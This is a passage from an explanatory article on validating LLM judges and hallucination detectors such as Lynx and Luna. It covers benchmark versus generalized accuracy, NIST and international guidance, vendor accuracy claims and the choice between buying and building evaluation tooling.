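NIST's *New Report* on statistical models, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of questions that the set represents. Evaluators often confuse the two. If the 350 pairs were a random sample of such a population, Opus's 95% interval for generalized accuracy would run from roughly 93% to 98%. Running the judge many more times on the same pairs wouldn't remove this uncertainty,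 because it comes from the choice of pairs.

NIST also tried a method that calculates accuracy from estimates of each question's difficulty and each model's ability. With 22 models and three benchmarks, this usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their answers to repeated questions were much less consistent on one task than on the other. A team can write a rule for the questions a judge always gets wrong, but a rule won't fix random errors.

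Even generalized accuracy extends only to questions like those in the benchmark. A narrow interval from JudgeBench doesn't cover refund replies.

### What public bodies recommend

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. As of early December, NIST's list of releases did not include a final version.

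Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It recommends further steps, including repeated runs, reports of how severe the failures are, and claims that specify whether a person will supervise the system. In its example, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. A judge might likewise be useful for choosing replies for people to review but dangerous if it blocks replies automatically.

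More specific advice on judges came in July, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The network's members are nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, and the European Union. Its guidance names LLM judges and recommends that evaluators:

- check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample
- consider several judges or rubrics and measure how well they agree
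- consider prediction-powered inference to correct the results
- keep the judge's logs as well as those of the model it grades
- report standard errors or intervals with the results

The representative sample fills the largest gap in Norman and colleagues' protocol because it has to come from the shop's own replies. But the guidance sets no sample size or minimum accuracy for a judge. When failures are rare, a representative sample also contains too few of them to measure the judge's sensitivity, so the shop would need to add known failures and analyse them separately.

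The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends separating the data used for tuning from the data used for the final result, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting a model's best performance. Developers can easily make the same mistake with a judge model if they rewrite its prompt until it agrees with the labels on 100 replies, then report its agreement on those same replies.

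The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. This split would suit the shop badly because only ten of its 200 labelled replies are failures, so the final test would have just 40 to 60 replies and two or three failures. The guidance does note that the number of items matters more than the percentages.

The same document warns that once a team commits to automatic grading, it may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score. The shop might count replies that mention 30 days because that is easy, when it wants to know whether customers understood the policy.

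The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation, how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents, so it leaves out much of what companies do with judges. Another draft, introduced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more relevant to these companies. It proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, on the grounds that AI uses vary too much for one fixed test.

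### Lynx and the test its makers built

The evidence sellers publish is often narrower, covering a judge's accuracy on a particular set of examples. For example, *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) presented Patronus AI's judge of the same name together with HaluBench, a new benchmark of 15,000 samples for testing it. Both of the company's founders were among the five authors.

Lynx is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. It reads a question, a document and an answer, explains its reasoning and returns PASS or FAIL. An answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds information that isn't in it.

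HaluBench tests whether a reply is faithful to the document it draws on, so even a judge with a perfect score would pass a reply that accurately repeated a shop's outdated help page.

To measure accuracy, a benchmark needs answers that are known to be wrong. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists HaluBench among the benchmarks that use a language model to write them. This takes much less work than searching real answers for mistakes, and the answers need little further labeling because the model was instructed to write something false. But these deliberate errors may differ from the ones a model makes when asked for a correct answer. The description also doesn't fit all of HaluBench, since Patronus AI's *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)* includes results for RAGTruth, a collection of natural model outputs.

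At launch, Patronus AI gave these advantages in accuracy:

| Judge | Compared with | Test | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx 70B | GPT-4o | PubMedQA (medical answers) | 8.3% |
| Lynx 70B | GPT-3.5 | Average of all tasks | 29.0% |
| Lynx 8B | Claude 3 Sonnet | HaluBench | 8.6% |
| Lynx 8B | Claude 3 Haiku | HaluBench | 18.4% |
| Lynx 8B | GPT-3.5 | HaluBench | 24.5% |

GPT-4o was the strongest rival in this list, and Lynx's advantage over it is for medical answers only. The full-benchmark results compare Lynx with weaker models. The list also omits Lynx's error rate. An advantage of 8.6 points could mean about 69% accuracy against 60%, or 97% against 88%, and a buyer would trust Lynx much more in the second case.

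All of these competitors are now obsolete, so the figures are out of date. Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* reports that a later version beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.2% on HaluBench. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, because a judge that is right 85% of the time has a margin of error of only about 0.6 points on 15,000 samples. But this is benchmark accuracy in NIST's sense, and a customer's documents may be nothing like those in HaluBench.

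### What outside researchers found

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) later compared Lynx with other detectors, using the 70-billion-parameter version because it did better than the smaller one in the paper's experiments. The paper left out Lynx's results on CovidQA, PubMedQA, DROP and FinanceBench because Lynx had been trained on those datasets.

Patronus AI reported that Lynx beat GPT-4o by 8.3% on PubMedQA. Lynx may have trained on different questions from those in the test, which is standard, but it would still have had practice with that kind of medical question and that style of wrong answer. The result therefore shows how well Lynx does on familiar material, whereas most buyers would use it on material it hasn't trained for.

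This advantage can disappear on other data. RubriX's lead over JEV mostly disappeared on data from outside the sources it was trained on. A paper that reported only the results from the training sources would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about RubriX's lead on other data.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* sets out the properties that a good benchmark for hallucination detectors should have and finds no existing benchmark with all of them. Benchmarks with long source documents are especially scarce, partly because long documents are hard for people to annotate. This scarcity would matter more for an insurer with an 80-page contract than for the shop with its one-page returns policy.

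### Luna, Vectara and incompatible numbers

Galileo, another evaluation software vendor, built the evaluator described in *Luna* (2024) on DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. Luna estimates whether the retrieved documents support each token of an answer, then marks the stretches with low support as hallucinated.

The finer detail is useful because Luna could highlight "60 days" in a long reply, which a reviewer could check in seconds. But like Lynx, it checks whether the retrieved documents support a claim, so a claim that passes may still be false.

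Such products are hard to compare on accuracy because developers report different measures. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* collects several of them. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, reports a balanced accuracy of 74% to 77%. A research method called AlignScore has an AUROC of 0.87, and another, SelfCheckGPT, scores 0.93 on a measure based on precision and sensitivity. These figures can't be used to rank the three, and the test data may differ as well.

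Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge that passes everything scores only 50%, however rare the failures are. But a score of 75% could mean that a judge catches three quarters of failures and wrongly flags a quarter of good answers, or that it catches half of failures and flags no good answers.

### The accuracy figure and the customer's traffic

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this difference either. Suppose two sellers each test a judge on a set where half the answers are failures, and both report 85% accuracy. The shop then uses each judge on 5,000 conversations a day, 50 of which are failures.

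| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 75% |
| Specificity | 75% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the seller's test | 85% | 85% |
| Failures caught per day | About 48 of 50 | About 38 of 50 |
| False alarms per day | About 1,240 | About 250 |
| Accuracy on the shop's conversations | 75% | 95% |

A buyer who saw only the 85% figure couldn't tell that judge A raises five times as many false alarms as judge B and misses one-fifth as many failures.

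The mix of examples in a benchmark also matters. According to Patronus AI, HaluBench has a high proportion of ambiguous hallucinations that are hard to detect, so a judge may do better on the more obvious mistakes in a real product. However, the labels for ambiguous examples are more open to dispute, so part of the gap between two judges may reflect which one interprets the examples as the labellers did. *HalluLens* (2025) makes a related criticism of another benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, whose emphasis on edge cases makes for rigorous testing but may make hallucinations look more common than they are in real use.

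The seller also decides what counts as a failure. Under Lynx's rule, a reply that adds "you can also return it in person" fails if the document doesn't say so. A shop might want a judge to catch this or might consider it harmless. HaluBench's labels wouldn't be wrong in either case, but the accuracy figure is useful only to a company that agrees with the rule.

### How sellers can answer these objections

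Patronus AI evaluated its own model, Lynx, but it answered that criticism well by releasing the model, the HaluBench benchmark and the evaluation code. Anyone could rerun the comparison, test Lynx on other data or look for bad labels. Its disclosures also helped outside researchers exclude the datasets that Lynx had trained on. Outsiders can't make these checks when a vendor publishes only an accuracy percentage.

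Publishing a test also makes it less reliable over time, because later models may train on its questions, whether or not their developers intend this, and then do better on it than on new material. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that does this, testing models on data they can't have seen in advance. The programme will start with models that interpret images, so it won't soon help someone choosing a model to judge text.

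Outsiders can't check the labels in a private test. The best private test for a customer is probably a set of its own labelled outputs that the seller has never seen.

Sellers can also offer to tune a judge on each customer's data, which would answer the objection that the benchmark doesn't include those data. In Patronus AI's own results, further training made Lynx 8B 13.3% more accurate than the standard Llama 3 model of the same size, which suggests that tuning can help a great deal. If training on examples from finance and medicine can make a judge more accurate in those fields, training on the shop's examples should help it judge the shop's replies.

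A vendor's published accuracy figure doesn't apply to a judge that has since been tuned for a customer. To measure the tuned judge's accuracy, the customer has to withhold some labelled outputs from the vendor. Otherwise, the vendor could report excellent agreement on the same examples it used for tuning. The customer therefore still has to label outputs, and a small customer may not have enough failures for both tuning and testing.

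Patronus AI argues that the alternatives are worse because judges based on GPT-4 and other proprietary models are unreliable, costly and hard to scale, and human evaluation isn't feasible in real time. It is right about human evaluation when a guardrail has to check a reply before the customer sees it, but validation can use stored replies, and people can label a few hundred of those over a week. The criticism of GPT-4 is also out of date. Companies can now choose among much stronger general models and very cheap specialised judges, so a vendor's judge has to beat those.

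### Buying a platform or building one

The best argument for an outside platform is that evaluation software is harder to write than it looks. Small bugs can distort results more than the choice of judge does. Jain and colleagues gained more from repairing unmatched verdicts than from combining 14 judges, and Han and Kim found a documented setting that had no effect. A vendor with many customers is more likely to have already seen such problems, and it can spread the cost of fixing them across those customers.

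Outside evaluators also have the advantage of being independent of the team that built the assistant. A team that wrote the prompt, the rubric and the labels is likely to have the same gap in all three, and it may relax its release criteria when a deadline is close. An outsider can ask, for example, why nobody has tested returns from abroad. Buying evaluation software doesn't guarantee this independence, because on most platforms the customer still writes the criteria and chooses the test cases.

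The argument for building an evaluation in-house is that a shop can't buy the most important parts. Only the shop knows its refund policy, which mistakes drive customers away and what happened after each release. Its staff also learn what their assistant gets wrong by reading its conversations. If they hand that work to a vendor, they may get a dashboard with a "hallucination score" that has little to do with their actual problems. Building in-house also keeps private conversations within the shop and protects it if a vendor closes a product, as OpenAI did with Evals.

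MagicSchool adjusted its language-model judges to its own needs, which made their flags far more precise, but tuning and running the judges took a lot of staff work. A company without engineers to spare might not tune or run them well.

Companies that build their own evaluation systems can now start from existing tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends shared frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they reduce mistakes in custom code and make results easier to reproduce. Real Python's *LLM Evaluation in Python* teaches programmers to build a small system that combines code checks with a judge calibrated against human labels. A company can also buy the software that stores traces and runs tests but write its own rubrics and keep its own labels. This seems the most sensible arrangement for many companies, since they buy only the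 part that is similar everywhere.

Nearly everyone who writes about validating model judges has a commercial interest in the subject. Patronus AI and Galileo benefit if companies believe that detecting mistakes requires a specialised judge. LangChain and Arize sell platforms, and they tend to assume in their advice that the reader will use one. Husain and Shankar, who urge teams to read their own traces, teach courses on how to do it, and Real Python sells programming courses. Public bodies have no product to promote, but the stated aim of the network's guidance is to support "trusted adoption" of AI, so they also have an interest in the outcome.

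The advice can be sound despite these interests. Arize's warning that 200 random replies may contain only ten failures makes its customers' work harder, which is a reason to take it seriously. Similarly, a seller's accuracy figure is more convincing when the seller also publishes the cases its judge missed.
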